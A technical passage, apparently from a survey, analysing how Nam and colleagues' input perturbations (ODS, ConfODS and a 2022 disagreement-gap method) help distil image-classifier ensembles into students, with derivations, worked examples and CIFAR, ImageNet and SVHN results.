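Malinin et al. and Li and Hoiem each needed a second set of images and could not control how much the ensemble's members disagreed on it. In 2021, Nam et al. altered the training images instead. The members agree on the unaltered images, but a small change in the right direction can make them disagree. The student then learns to match the members on the altered images.

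Altered images stay very close to the training images they came from. Ensemble members disagree more on the transfer set, but it still contains nothing like a house number, so any improvement on house numbers has to come from generalisation.

### Output-diversified sampling

The method for choosing the direction comes from research on fooling classifiers. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) wanted varied starting points for these attacks. They found that random noise provided few, because very different noise patterns produced almost the same network outputs. They instead used output-diversified sampling (ODS), which picks a random direction in output space and uses the gradient to find the image change that moves the output fastest in that direction. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, outputs from ODS starting points were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for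 uniform noise.

Nam and colleagues applied ODS to class probabilities, where Tashiro and colleagues had used logits. For each training image $x$, they draw one weight per class, uniformly between −1 and 1, and pick one ensemble member $r$ at random. With $w$ for the vector of weights and $p_r$ for the member's prediction, softened with the distillation temperature, the perturbation is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top p_r(x)\big)}{\big\lVert \nabla_x\big(w^\top p_r(x)\big)\big\rVert_2}, \qquad \tilde x = x + \eta\,\varepsilon$$

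The gradient points towards images on which highly weighted classes are more probable. If "ship" has a weight of 0.9 and "truck" a weight of −0.8, the step tends to raise the probability of "ship" and lower that of "truck". The weights change each time the image is used, so the student learns from many nearby versions of it during training.

Nam and colleagues set the step size $\eta$ to 1/255, which is one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But $\varepsilon$ has length 1 across all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, so the formula, read literally, changes a typical value by only about a fiftieth of a level. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the step for the same method as $\sqrt{D}/255$, where $D$ is the number of values, which changes a typical value by about one level. The 2021 experiments may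 have used this longer step too, but anyone reproducing them should try both.

A variant called ConfODS scales the step by the chosen member's confidence:

$$\tilde x = x + \eta\,\Big(\max_c p_{r,c}(x)\Big)\,\varepsilon$$

The factor is at most 1, so ConfODS shortens the step for images where the member is unsure and leaves it almost unchanged for images where the member is nearly certain. The latter images have the targets with the least disagreement.

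### One training step

The student is a BatchEnsemble network trained by one-to-one distillation. For every batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the class weights $w$ and the member $r$.
2. Compute the gradient of $w^\top p_r(x)$ and take the step to $\tilde x$.
3. Evaluate all the members on $\tilde x$ to get their targets.
4. Evaluate all the subnetworks on $\tilde x$ and compare each with its own member.
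5. Evaluate the subnetworks on the unaltered $x$ and compare them with the true label $y$.
6. Update the student's weights to lower the combined loss.

The loss is

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[-(1-\alpha)\ln q_{m,y}(x)\;-\;\alpha\,T^2\sum_c p_{m,c}(\tilde x)\,\ln q_{m,c}(\tilde x)\Big]$$

The temperature $T$ softens both predictions in the second term, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that softening produces. Nam and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$ throughout, with $T = 4$ on CIFAR-10 and $T = 1$ on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

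Only the distillation term uses the altered image. If the label term used it too, it would push every subnetwork towards the same answer on images that were altered to bring out different answers.

All members share one altered image. This saves computation because a separate perturbation for each member would require a gradient through every network in the ensemble, while ODS needs only one.

### A worked example

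Suppose an input has two values, $a$ and $b$, and two ensemble members give class 1 the probabilities $\sigma(3a+b)$ and $\sigma(3a-b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the training point (2, 0), both members give $\sigma(6) = 0.998$, so a student can't learn from this point that they depend on $b$ in opposite ways.

The first member's gradient points in the direction (3, 1). A step of length 1.5 against it, exaggerated to make the effect visible, leads to about (0.58, −0.47), where the first member gives 0.78 and the second 0.90. A step of the same length along $b$ leads to (2, 1.5), where the members give 0.999 and 0.989.

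| Point | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Step against member 1's gradient | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| Step along $b$ | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.003 |

The gradient step works mainly by moving the point towards the boundary between the classes, where small differences between the members' log-odds have more effect on their probabilities. The members differ only along $b$, and after the step in that direction their log-odds are further apart, by 3.0 instead of 0.95. But both members are so confident there that the difference hardly affects their probabilities. A student that learns from logits, like the latent factor student of Park and colleagues, could learn more from the step along $b$.

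ODS takes the useful step on only half its draws here. With two classes, the random weights determine only whether the step follows the gradient or goes against it. Following the gradient leads to a point where both members assign class 1 a probability above 0.9999, so their disagreement almost disappears.

Something similar happens with more classes. Suppose the chosen member is nearly certain of class $c$ and one rival class $d$ has most of the remaining probability. Then

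$$w^\top p \approx w_c + (w_d - w_c)\,p_d$$

and the step raises the rival's probability only if $w_d > w_c$, which is true on half the draws. On the other half, the member becomes even more certain. The gain in average disagreement that Nam and colleagues report is therefore an average over both kinds of step.

### One member's gradient for the whole ensemble

ODS never calculates disagreement. It looks for a large change in one member's output, and assumes that the same step will also change the other members' outputs, in different ways. Nam and colleagues express the assumption as $\nabla p_1 \approx R\,\nabla p_2$, where $R$ is some matrix that mixes the classes. It follows that

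$$w^\top \nabla p_1 \approx (R^\top w)^\top \nabla p_2$$

so a step computed from member 1 with weights $w$ is also an ODS step for member 2, with weights $R^\top w$. The two members' outputs then move in different directions.

But this needs $R$ to differ from the identity matrix, which the assumption does not guarantee. If two members had identical gradients, their outputs would start to move in the same way. In the worked example, the cosine between the gradients is 0.8. If the gradients were perpendicular, the second member would stay at 0.998 while the first fell to 0.78, and the mutual information would be 0.078, more than five times as high. Nam and colleagues want to avoid this case too, arguing that such an input would act as an adversarial example, fooling the member it was made for and making the members disagree completely, and would be of little use for distillation.

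They also describe choosing a member at random as an approximate way to climb the objective $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_m w_m^\top p_m(x)\big]$, with independent random weights for each member. But the weights average to zero, so this expectation is zero for every image and gives no direction in which to move it.

Two experiments support the assumption that gradients transfer. Tashiro and colleagues made perturbations with one ImageNet network and tested them on another with a different architecture. The second network's outputs were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for Gaussian noise. The effect disappeared when they made the perturbations with an untrained network. However, they compared one network's outputs on many versions of an image, whereas distillation needs several networks to differ on the same version.

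In the other experiment, Nam and colleagues measured disagreement directly, as the average pairwise KL divergence between the members of a four-network ensemble. It was 0.022 on unaltered training images, 0.174 with ODS perturbations computed from an extra CIFAR-10 network outside the ensemble, and 0.476 with perturbations computed from a member. Most of the increase therefore depends on using a member.

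A rough calculation suggests this may be because much of the disagreement comes from one member moving away from the rest. In a four-member ensemble, half the pairs include the member that supplied the gradient. If the other three disagree among themselves by 0.174, as they would under an outsider's perturbation, the pairs with that member must average 0.778 to give 0.476 overall. A different member moves each time, so the student still sees all of them deviate, but these deviations may not resemble the way members disagree on natural images.

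In 2022, Nam and colleagues acknowledged that gradients do not always transfer, and replaced ODS with a perturbation based directly on disagreement among the ensemble members and among the student's subnetworks.

### The Jacobian-matching argument

Nam and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to distil on altered images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, argued that distilling on slightly noisy inputs makes the student match both the teacher's outputs and its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. A student that matches both reproduces the teacher's behaviour around each training image. For an ensemble, this would include how the members' predictions start to diverge as the input moves away from the image.

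Srinivas and Fleuret start from the squared error between teacher and student. Let $\delta_c = p_c - q_c$ be the difference in their outputs for class $c$, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input value. They expand the outputs to first order and obtain the error on the clean image plus $s^2\sum_c\lVert\nabla\delta_c\rVert^2$, which penalises any difference between the Jacobians. A second-order expansion gives

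$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c \delta_c(x+\varepsilon)^2\Big] = \sum_c\Big[\delta_c^2 + s^2\lVert\nabla\delta_c\rVert^2 + s^2\,\delta_c\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2\delta_c\big)\Big] + O(s^4)$$

where $\nabla^2$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term in the brackets depends on curvature and is the same order in $s$ as the Jacobian term, so a small $s$ is no reason to ignore it. It vanishes if the student already matches the teacher at $x$, or if both functions are straight there. Networks built from rectified linear units are locally straight in their logits, but their probabilities are curved.

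Distillation normally uses cross-entropy, for which more terms go missing. If the perturbations average to zero, the expected loss to second order is

$$-\sum_c \mathbb{E}\Big[p_c\ln q_c + \frac{(\varepsilon^\top\nabla p_c)(\varepsilon^\top\nabla q_c)}{q_c} + \tfrac12 \ln q_c\;\varepsilon^\top\nabla^2 p_c\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,p_c\,\varepsilon^\top\big(\nabla^2\ln q_c\big)\varepsilon\Big]$$

Nam and colleagues keep the first two terms and call the second one Jacobian matching. The two terms they drop are of the same order in the step size, and the argument fails without them. The second term alone rewards steeper slopes without limit, since doubling every slope of the student doubles the reward even if the slopes already match. The final term contains the penalty that prevents this.

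The omitted terms partly rescue the conclusion. If the student's prediction equals the member's at $x$, everything that depends on the student's slopes combines into

$$\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\varepsilon^\top\nabla\ln p_c - \varepsilon^\top\nabla\ln q_c\big)^2\Big]$$

plus a constant, and this is lowest when the slopes agree along the perturbations. At other points, the curvature terms can pull the student elsewhere.

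A larger doubt is that the expansion holds only for small steps. In the worked example, the first member's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.78. The tangent at the training point gives 0.986, and adding the curvature term gives 0.958. ODS reveals disagreement by moving images to where confident members' probabilities change quickly, and a Taylor expansion around the training image is inaccurate there. Nam and colleagues call the method a heuristic without a theoretical guarantee.

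The Jacobian view helps explain why ODS differs from Gaussian noise. An ensemble member's ten class probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients span at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR image space. A small step changes that member's prediction only if part of it lies in this subspace. On average, at most 0.3% (9/3,072) of the squared length of Gaussian noise does, while an ODS step lies entirely within the subspace.

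Measured Jacobians support the theory weakly, since ODS brings the student's Jacobian closer to the teacher's but leaves them far from matching. Nam and colleagues computed the cosine between the two on CIFAR-10 validation images, where 1 means they point the same way. It was 0.173 for a student trained from scratch, 0.286 after ordinary distillation, 0.295 with Gaussian noise and 0.328 with ODS. Perturbations from an outside network did as well as those from a member, at 0.333.

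Closer Jacobians also may not make a better student when there is plenty of data. Srinivas and Fleuret trained students with an explicit Jacobian penalty on CIFAR-100. With five images per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 27.0% to 33.4%, but with all 500 it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 54.6%. Their students copied a single network, so these experiments did not test whether the penalty preserves disagreement.

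### How much disagreement the student learns

Gaussian noise is the natural control for ODS because it also gives the student new inputs close to the training images. If any small change to the images were enough, noise would work as well as ODS. Nam and colleagues measured the average pairwise KL divergence between the four members of a CIFAR-10 ensemble and between the four subnetworks of each student.

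| Predictions | Images | Average pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Training | 0.022 |
| Ensemble | Training, with Gaussian noise | 0.025 |
| Ensemble | Training, with ODS | 0.476 |
| Ensemble | Test | 0.225 |
| Student trained from scratch | Test | 0.014 |
| Student distilled without perturbation | Test | 0.008 |
| Student distilled with Gaussian noise | Test | 0.011 |
| Student distilled with ODS | Test | 0.024 |

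Noise barely changes the ensemble's disagreement, while ODS makes it about 20 times as large, which is more than twice the disagreement on ordinary test images. The targets made with ODS therefore contain plenty of disagreement, and the student distilled on them shows three times as much disagreement on test images as the student distilled without perturbation.

Even so, the student's disagreement is only 11% of the ensemble's on the same test images. ODS largely removes the shortage of disagreement in the targets, so something else must limit the student. The subnetworks share nearly all their weights, which may keep them from diverging as much as independent networks do, and the label loss still pulls them all to the same answers on clean images. Nam and colleagues did not compare each subnetwork with its own member image by image, so some of the student's disagreement may also fall on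 different images from the ensemble's.

### Results on ordinary test images

The next table compares four-member ensembles with their students. The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-32s, and the CIFAR-100 networks are Wide ResNets about 80 times as large. Nam and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model, so differences in NLL can't come only from differences in overall confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | NLL | ECE |
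|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 94.4% | 0.167 | 0.008 | 82.5% | 0.661 | 0.022 |
| Student from scratch | 93.4% | 0.204 | 0.008 | 80.3% | 0.755 | 0.027 |
| Distilled, no perturbation | 94.0% | 0.188 | 0.009 | 80.5% | 0.744 | 0.021 |
| Distilled, Gaussian noise | 93.9% | 0.187 | 0.009 | 80.4% | 0.761 | 0.022 |
| Distilled, ODS | 93.9% | 0.181 | 0.006 | 81.9% | 0.674 | 0.026 |
| Distilled, ConfODS | 94.0% | 0.180 | 0.007 | 81.9% | 0.672 | 0.024 |

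On CIFAR-100, ODS cut the NLL from 0.744 to 0.674 and closed 84% of the gap to the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it closed a third of the gap. Gaussian noise did not help on either dataset, so the gains depend on the direction of the perturbation. ConfODS did not beat ODS by more than the variation between runs.

ODS did not improve ECE on CIFAR-100 once every model had its own temperature. Before scaling, ECE was 0.023 for the ODS student and 0.073 for the student without perturbation. ODS reduced NLL by 0.123 before scaling and by 0.070 afterwards, so a little over half of the NLL improvement is something temperature scaling can't provide, and some of this comes from higher accuracy.

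Nam and colleagues also convert each NLL into the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble would match it. Moving the images raised the CIFAR-100 student from 1.6 networks to 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs. On CIFAR-10, it raised the student of a four-member ensemble from 2.0 to 2.5 and the student of an eight-member ensemble from 2.4 to 3.0. The larger ensemble's four extra members therefore added the equivalent of only about half a network to the student.

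A BatchEnsemble student saves more memory than time. The CIFAR-100 student has a quarter of the ensemble's weights, but each of its subnetworks must still be run on every image. Nam and colleagues timed somewhat smaller networks of the same kind in 2022. An ensemble took 0.390 milliseconds per image, a BatchEnsemble student took 0.288 and a single network took 0.107.

Smaller students also improved, though unevenly. A CIFAR-100 student with 9.2 million weights improved from an NLL of 0.804 to 0.742. On Tiny ImageNet, a student of the same design improved only from 1.432 to 1.408 in a single run, still well above its ensemble's 1.242. Nam and colleagues also tested a different kind of student, a single network that takes several images at once and predicts a label for each. Its NLL on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.720 to 0.692, so the benefit doesn't depend on BatchEnsemble.

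They also compared ConfODS with distribution distillation on CIFAR-10. The Dirichlet student of a four-member ensemble had an NLL of 0.260, versus 0.180 for the ConfODS student. This was one run of someone else's reimplementation, and the students differed in both output format and transfer set. The BatchEnsemble student distilled without perturbation had an NLL of 0.188, so the altered images can't account for most of the difference.

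### Why adversarial perturbations fail

An adversarial perturbation might work as well as ODS if disagreement were all that mattered. It uses the same kind of gradient, but with the true label in place of the random class weights, and steps in the direction that most increases the classification loss. The useful step in the two-class worked example is the same as the adversarial step when class 1 is correct.

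Nam and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 student on such images. The student reached 93.3% accuracy and an NLL of 0.194, both worse than the 94.0% and 0.188 of the student distilled without perturbation. They conclude that perturbations can harm the student if they increase disagreement without keeping the members accurate.

The result fits that conclusion but doesn't isolate the cause, because they did not report how much the members disagreed on the adversarial images. An adversarial step always moves away from the correct class, which biases the members' targets towards wrong answers. ODS makes a confident member less sure on about half the draws and more sure on the rest, and the class that gains probability varies with the weights drawn. This balance may matter as much to the student as the disagreement. Comparing perturbations that produce equal disagreement but different member accuracies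 would separate the two effects.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Nam and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C to test whether these gains last under dataset shift. They averaged the results over all the corruptions and this time did not apply temperature scaling.

| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 73.5% | 1.036 | 0.093 | 53.9% | 2.091 | 0.096 |
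| Student from scratch | 70.4% | 1.723 | 0.204 | 52.4% | 2.953 | 0.255 |
| Distilled, no perturbation | 72.7% | 1.485 | 0.196 | 53.0% | 2.585 | 0.216 |
| Distilled, Gaussian noise | 72.7% | 1.487 | 0.194 | 52.8% | 2.654 | 0.218 |
| Distilled, ODS | 70.5% | 1.406 | 0.178 | 53.9% | 2.109 | 0.104 |
| Distilled, ConfODS | 70.8% | 1.404 | 0.180 | 54.2% | 2.083 | 0.101 |

On CIFAR-100-C, ODS reduced the student's ECE from 0.216 to 0.104, close to the ensemble's 0.096. It also slightly improved the student's accuracy.

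On CIFAR-10-C, the ECE fell only from 0.196 to 0.178, while accuracy dropped from 72.7% to 70.5%. That drop is more than four times the standard deviation between runs, and it erases nearly all the accuracy distillation had gained over training from scratch. The NLL still improved because the student was less confident when it was wrong.

Nam and colleagues do not explain the lost accuracy. The CIFAR-10 student has 0.47 million weights and the CIFAR-100 student has 36.6 million, so the smaller one may have lacked the capacity to also fit the altered images. But the experiments also differed in temperature and number of classes, and either difference could be the reason.

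The CIFAR-100-C result is hard to interpret because it doesn't use temperature scaling. The unperturbed student was already overconfident on clean images, where scaling cut its ECE from 0.073 to 0.021. The same temperature would have lowered its confidence on corrupted images too, and probably its ECE. The ODS student needed almost no correction on clean images, so scaling would have changed its results less. A fair comparison would fit each student's temperature on clean validation images and test both students on corrupted ones.

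In the 2022 paper, Nam and colleagues ran something close to a second trial, with less favourable results. They used ConfODS to distil four-member ensembles of smaller Wide ResNets into BatchEnsemble students. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the NLL after temperature scaling improved from 0.201 to 0.188. On CIFAR-100, which had shown the large gains a year earlier, it worsened slightly, from 0.863 to 0.873.

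After training, they averaged each student's subnetworks into a single network and tested it on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100-C, ConfODS left the ECE practically unchanged, at 0.326 instead of 0.321, but accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, the ECE was 0.200 instead of 0.203, and accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.2%, a drop similar to the one in 2021.

The smaller networks are one possible reason for the difference on CIFAR-100. Another is the distillation temperature, which was 4 in 2022 and 1 in 2021. In 2021, Nam and colleagues found that even without perturbation, validation NLL on CIFAR-100 was worse at a temperature of 4 (0.827) than at 1 (0.757). The 2022 students were also trained without the label loss. ODS can evidently bring a student close to its ensemble under dataset shift, but it did so in only one of these settings.

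### Entropy on house numbers

For OOD data, Nam and colleagues compared the entropy of each model's average prediction on ordinary test images and on SVHN house numbers.

| Model | CIFAR-10 test images | SVHN | CIFAR-100 test images | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.814 | 0.894 | 2.093 |
| Distilled, no perturbation | 0.059 | 0.381 | 0.425 | 1.226 |
| Distilled, Gaussian noise | 0.061 | 0.359 | 0.446 | 1.301 |
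| Distilled, ODS | 0.091 | 0.586 | 0.816 | 2.072 |
| Distilled, ConfODS | 0.085 | 0.579 | 0.808 | 2.024 |

With ODS, the CIFAR-100 student's entropy on house numbers rose from 1.226 to 2.072, almost equal to the ensemble's. The CIFAR-10 student's entropy rose about halfway to its ensemble's.

These averages don't show whether ODS improves detection, because ODS also raised the entropy on familiar images. For the CIFAR-100 students, average entropy on SVHN was 2.9 times that on familiar images without perturbation and 2.5 times with ODS. For the CIFAR-10 students, the ratio was about 6.4 either way. These ratios don't determine the AUROC either, so the students trained with ODS could be better, worse or equally good detectors compared with those trained without perturbation.

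Entropy also measures total uncertainty, so these figures don't show whether the subnetworks disagree. Nam and colleagues measured their students' disagreement on CIFAR-10 test images but not on SVHN, so the effect of the altered images on disagreement outside the training distribution remains unmeasured.

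## Perturbing inputs according to what the student has missed

ODS alters an image in the same way whether or not the student's subnetworks have already learned how the ensemble's members differ on that image. Nam and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a perturbation that moves images to where the members disagree but the subnetworks still agree.

### The gap between two disagreements

Let $S_{\text{ens}}(x)$ be the average KL divergence over all pairs of different ensemble members, and $S_{\text{stu}}(x)$ the same average over the student's subnetworks. The perturbation follows the gradient of the difference:

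$$\tilde x = x + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(S_{\text{ens}}(x) - S_{\text{stu}}(x)\big)}{\big\lVert \nabla_x\big(S_{\text{ens}}(x) - S_{\text{stu}}(x)\big)\big\rVert_2}$$

The exact gradient would require a pass back through every member and every subnetwork. Nam and colleagues instead draw two different indices $i$ and $j$ for each step and use only those two members and the two subnetworks that copy them:

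$$\hat S_{\text{ens}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_i]\,\|\,p_j\big), \qquad \hat S_{\text{stu}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[q_i]\,\|\,q_j\big)$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that the calculation treats that prediction as a constant. They found that this made training more stable. Each subnetwork then learns to match its own member on the altered image, as before.

The new method follows the gradient of the distance between two members, whereas ODS follows a single member's gradient. A small enough step along the full gradient will increase that distance regardless of how the two members' own gradients are related, so the method does not need gradients to transfer.

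Blocking the gradient weakens this guarantee. The two members from the earlier worked example, $\sigma(3a+b)$ and $\sigma(3a-b)$, give 0.9978 and 0.9973 at (2, 0.1). The table shows the result of a step from that point, again with an exaggerated length (1.5), and with the student's term left out.

| Gradient | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through both members | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.006 |
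| Blocked through member 1 | 0.909 | 0.761 | 0.021 |
| Blocked through member 2 | 0.99998 | 0.99994 | 0.000 |

With member 1 blocked, the step makes the less confident member even less confident, which moves the point towards the class boundary. With member 2 blocked, the step makes the more confident member even more confident. The calculation leaves out the effect on member 2, which also becomes more confident, so the disagreement vanishes. Blocking still produces more disagreement on average here than the full gradient does, but half of the draws are wasted, as with ODS.

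The student's term changes the direction of the step during training. The averaged student described below starts with identical subnetworks, so their disagreement is zero everywhere and the first step depends only on the ensemble. As the subnetworks learn to differ where the members differ, the gradient of their disagreement cancels more of the ensemble's, and the step turns towards disagreement they have not yet learned. If they copied their members perfectly around an image, the two gradients would cancel completely. But the step always has the same length, so even a small difference between the gradients moves the image the full distance.

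On CIFAR-100, Nam and colleagues found that their perturbation increased the ensemble's disagreement throughout training. Early on, the student's subnetworks also disagreed much less on the perturbed images than on the originals, but this effect faded later. They suggest that the subnetworks had by then become diverse over a wide range of inputs. ConfODS, the version of ODS that scales the step by confidence, also increased the ensemble's disagreement but had no significant effect on the student's.

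### A student averaged into one network

The student trains as a BatchEnsemble whose rescaling vectors all start at 1, and a penalty pulls them towards 1 so that the subnetworks stay close together. After training, Nam and colleagues average the rescaling matrices to get one network with weights $W \circ \frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_m s_m^{\top}$. This network runs as fast as one trained on its own.

That network, like a mean student, makes one prediction per image, so its output can't separate disagreement from ambiguity. The results below therefore show how much training on more disagreement improves the average prediction, not whether the finished student keeps that disagreement.

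Averaging weights also differs from averaging predictions. If the logits change roughly linearly between the subnetworks, the averaged network outputs their average logits. Suppose one subnetwork gives a class a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.2. The average of these probabilities is 0.60, but averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.94. The averaged network could therefore be overconfident where its subnetworks differed most.

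This may matter little if the subnetworks hardly differ. When Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small BatchEnsemble on handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between its subnetworks' weights was close to 1. On CIFAR-100, the averaged student of Nam and colleagues even did better than an ordinary BatchEnsemble student distilled with the same perturbation, with an NLL of 0.772 against 0.798 after temperature scaling. The two students differed in initialisation and regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

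### Results on ordinary test images

On CIFAR-100, the researchers distilled four Wide ResNets into students of the same size.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, not distilled | 77.9% | 0.893 | 0.060 | 0.882 |
| Plain distillation | 79.1% | 1.038 | 0.130 | 0.861 |
| Averaged student, no perturbation | 79.5% | 0.993 | 0.124 | 0.837 |
| With ConfODS | 79.3% | 0.955 | 0.115 | 0.840 |
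| With ensemble disagreement alone | 79.4% | 0.861 | 0.084 | 0.819 |
| With ensemble minus student disagreement | 80.0% | 0.792 | 0.067 | 0.772 |
| Ensemble | 81.4% | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.700 |

Before scaling, the new perturbation cuts the averaged student's NLL from 0.993 to 0.792. But 0.993 is a poor baseline, since an ordinary network trained without the ensemble reaches 0.893. Distillation made the students more accurate but badly overconfident. Distilling from one network had the same effect, with an NLL of 1.039, so the ensemble is not the cause. The cause may be the distillation temperature of 4 or the absence of a loss on the true labels.

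Temperature scaling corrects most of the overconfidence and shrinks the perturbation's gain from 0.201 to 0.065. Fitting a single temperature would therefore provide about two-thirds of the improvement.

Scaling also changes which part of the method seems to matter most. Before scaling, maximising the ensemble's disagreement accounts for 0.132 of the 0.201 gain. After scaling, it accounts for 0.018 of the 0.065 gain, and subtracting the student's disagreement provides the other 0.047. That 0.047 is the best evidence for taking the student into account, because a single temperature could not have produced it.

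Without perturbation, increasing the ensemble from two members to four barely helped, lowering the scaled NLL of plain distillation from 0.864 to 0.861. With the new perturbation, the same increase lowered the averaged student's scaled NLL from 0.798 to 0.772.

On CIFAR-10, the new method has little advantage over ODS. With a four-member ensemble, the averaged student's scaled NLL was 0.194 without perturbation, 0.186 with ConfODS and 0.181 with the new method. With eight members, ConfODS reached 0.179 and the new method 0.178.

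Park and colleagues included the averaged student as a baseline in 2025. On CIFAR-100 it had an ECE of 0.134 and an NLL of 1.011, while their latent factor student had an NLL of 0.897. The baseline's figures are close to those of the unperturbed student from 2022, so they are probably weak evidence about the effect of the perturbation.

### Calibration on corrupted images

The next table gives averages over all corruptions and strengths, without temperature scaling. Every student learned from a four-member ensemble.

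| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 48.8% | 3.410 | 0.341 | 72.5% | 1.492 | 0.202 |
| Averaged student | 50.0% | 3.178 | 0.321 | 72.7% | 1.522 | 0.203 |
| With ConfODS | 47.2% | 3.273 | 0.326 | 70.2% | 1.477 | 0.200 |
| With new perturbation | 51.4% | 2.507 | 0.208 | 73.2% | 1.237 | 0.171 |
| Ensemble | 51.1% | 2.296 | 0.114 | 73.2% | 1.025 | 0.092 |

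On CIFAR-100-C, the new perturbation closes 76% of the averaged student's gap to the ensemble in NLL and 55% in ECE. On CIFAR-10-C, it closes 57% of the gap in NLL and 29% in ECE. It also avoids the loss of accuracy that ConfODS causes on both datasets, and its students are as accurate as the ensemble on corrupted images.

Temperature scaling could probably produce part of the calibration gain, as in the 2021 tests. But the rise in accuracy from 50.0% to 51.4% on CIFAR-100-C must come from the perturbation.

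### Entropy on unfamiliar images

Nam and colleagues plotted histograms of entropy on three OOD datasets, SVHN, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Students trained with the new perturbation were less certain about these images than the other students, and their histograms looked more like the ensemble's.

As in 2021, the effect on detection remains unknown because the paper gives no AUROC. The lower ECE on clean images suggests that these students became less confident in general.

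### Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet

The gains shrink on larger datasets. On Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18, the perturbation lowered the averaged student's scaled NLL from 1.312 to 1.290, closing a little over half the gap to the ensemble's 1.272. With ConfODS, it was 1.313.

On ImageNet, the researchers distilled two ResNet-50 networks into one. After scaling, NLL was 0.913 for an ordinary network, 0.900 after plain distillation, 0.895 for the averaged student and 0.892 with the perturbation. The ensemble reached 0.859. These figures appear to come from single runs, so the perturbation's 0.003 improvement over the averaged student could easily be chance.

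One possible reason is that a ResNet-50 does not fit ImageNet's 1.28 million training images nearly as closely as a Wide ResNet fits CIFAR-100. The ensemble members would then already disagree on unaltered images, so perturbing the images would reveal less additional disagreement. The ImageNet students also trained at a temperature of 1 and were not very overconfident before perturbation, with an ECE of 0.029.

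### Why ODS helped so much less than in 2021

In the original tests by Nam and colleagues, ODS brought CIFAR-100 students much closer to their ensemble. The next table compares those tests with the later ones, using NLL before scaling. Width is the width of a Wide ResNet's layers as a multiple of the standard width.

| Year | Width of members | Student | Temperature | No perturbation | ConfODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
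| 2021 | 10 | BatchEnsemble, width 10 | 1 | 0.803 | 0.678 |
| 2021 | 10 | BatchEnsemble, width 5 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.735 |
| 2021 | 10 | BatchEnsemble, width 2 | 1 | 1.207 | 0.901 |
| 2022 | 4 | BatchEnsemble, width 4 | 4 | 1.035 | 1.002 |
| 2022 | 4 | Averaged, width 4 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.955 |

The student's size does not explain the difference. In 2021, the smallest student, with 1.5 million weights, gained the most from ConfODS. Averaging the subnetworks does not explain it either, because in 2022 the ordinary BatchEnsemble student gained just as little as the averaged one.

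The missing label loss and the different stated step length are unlikely causes, because both changes also applied to CIFAR-10, where ConfODS helped about equally in the two papers. ConfODS lowered the BatchEnsemble student's NLL there from 0.252 to 0.211 in the 2021 paper and from 0.275 to 0.223 in the 2022 paper.

That leaves the ensemble and the temperature as the main possible causes on CIFAR-100. Narrower members may behave differently under ODS, and a temperature of 4 changes both the targets and the gradient that ODS follows. That temperature can't be harmful everywhere, since the CIFAR-10 students used it in both years. Repeating the 2022 experiment at a temperature of 1 would help separate the two causes.

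Gradients do not always transfer, but this is probably not the only problem, because maximising disagreement directly improved NLL by only 0.018 after scaling.

### Training cost

On one graphics card, plain distillation on CIFAR-100 took 1.6 hours, the averaged student 3.3 hours, and the averaged student with the perturbation 5.3 hours. Training the four-member ensemble took another 6.2 hours, so the full procedure took 11.5 hours.

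Training an ordinary network would take about a quarter of the ensemble's training time, or roughly 1.6 hours. The whole method takes about seven times as long as training one network and fitting a temperature, but it lowers NLL from 0.882 to 0.772. It doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished student, so the extra training time is worthwhile for a model that will classify millions of images.

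### Later methods that use the gap between teacher and student

More recent work has kept the idea of training where the student falls short, but usually with one teacher. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to make new training images. Write $t_y$ for the teacher's probability for the intended class $y$ and $q_y$ for the student's. They edit a real photograph towards a different class, then adjust it to minimise

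$$q_y(x)^2 + \big(1 - t_y(x)\big)^2$$

The loss is lowest where the teacher assigns the class a high probability and the student assigns it a low one. A separate student, trained beforehand on the real images, supplies $q_y$, so the target stays fixed during training, unlike the target in Nam and colleagues' perturbation.

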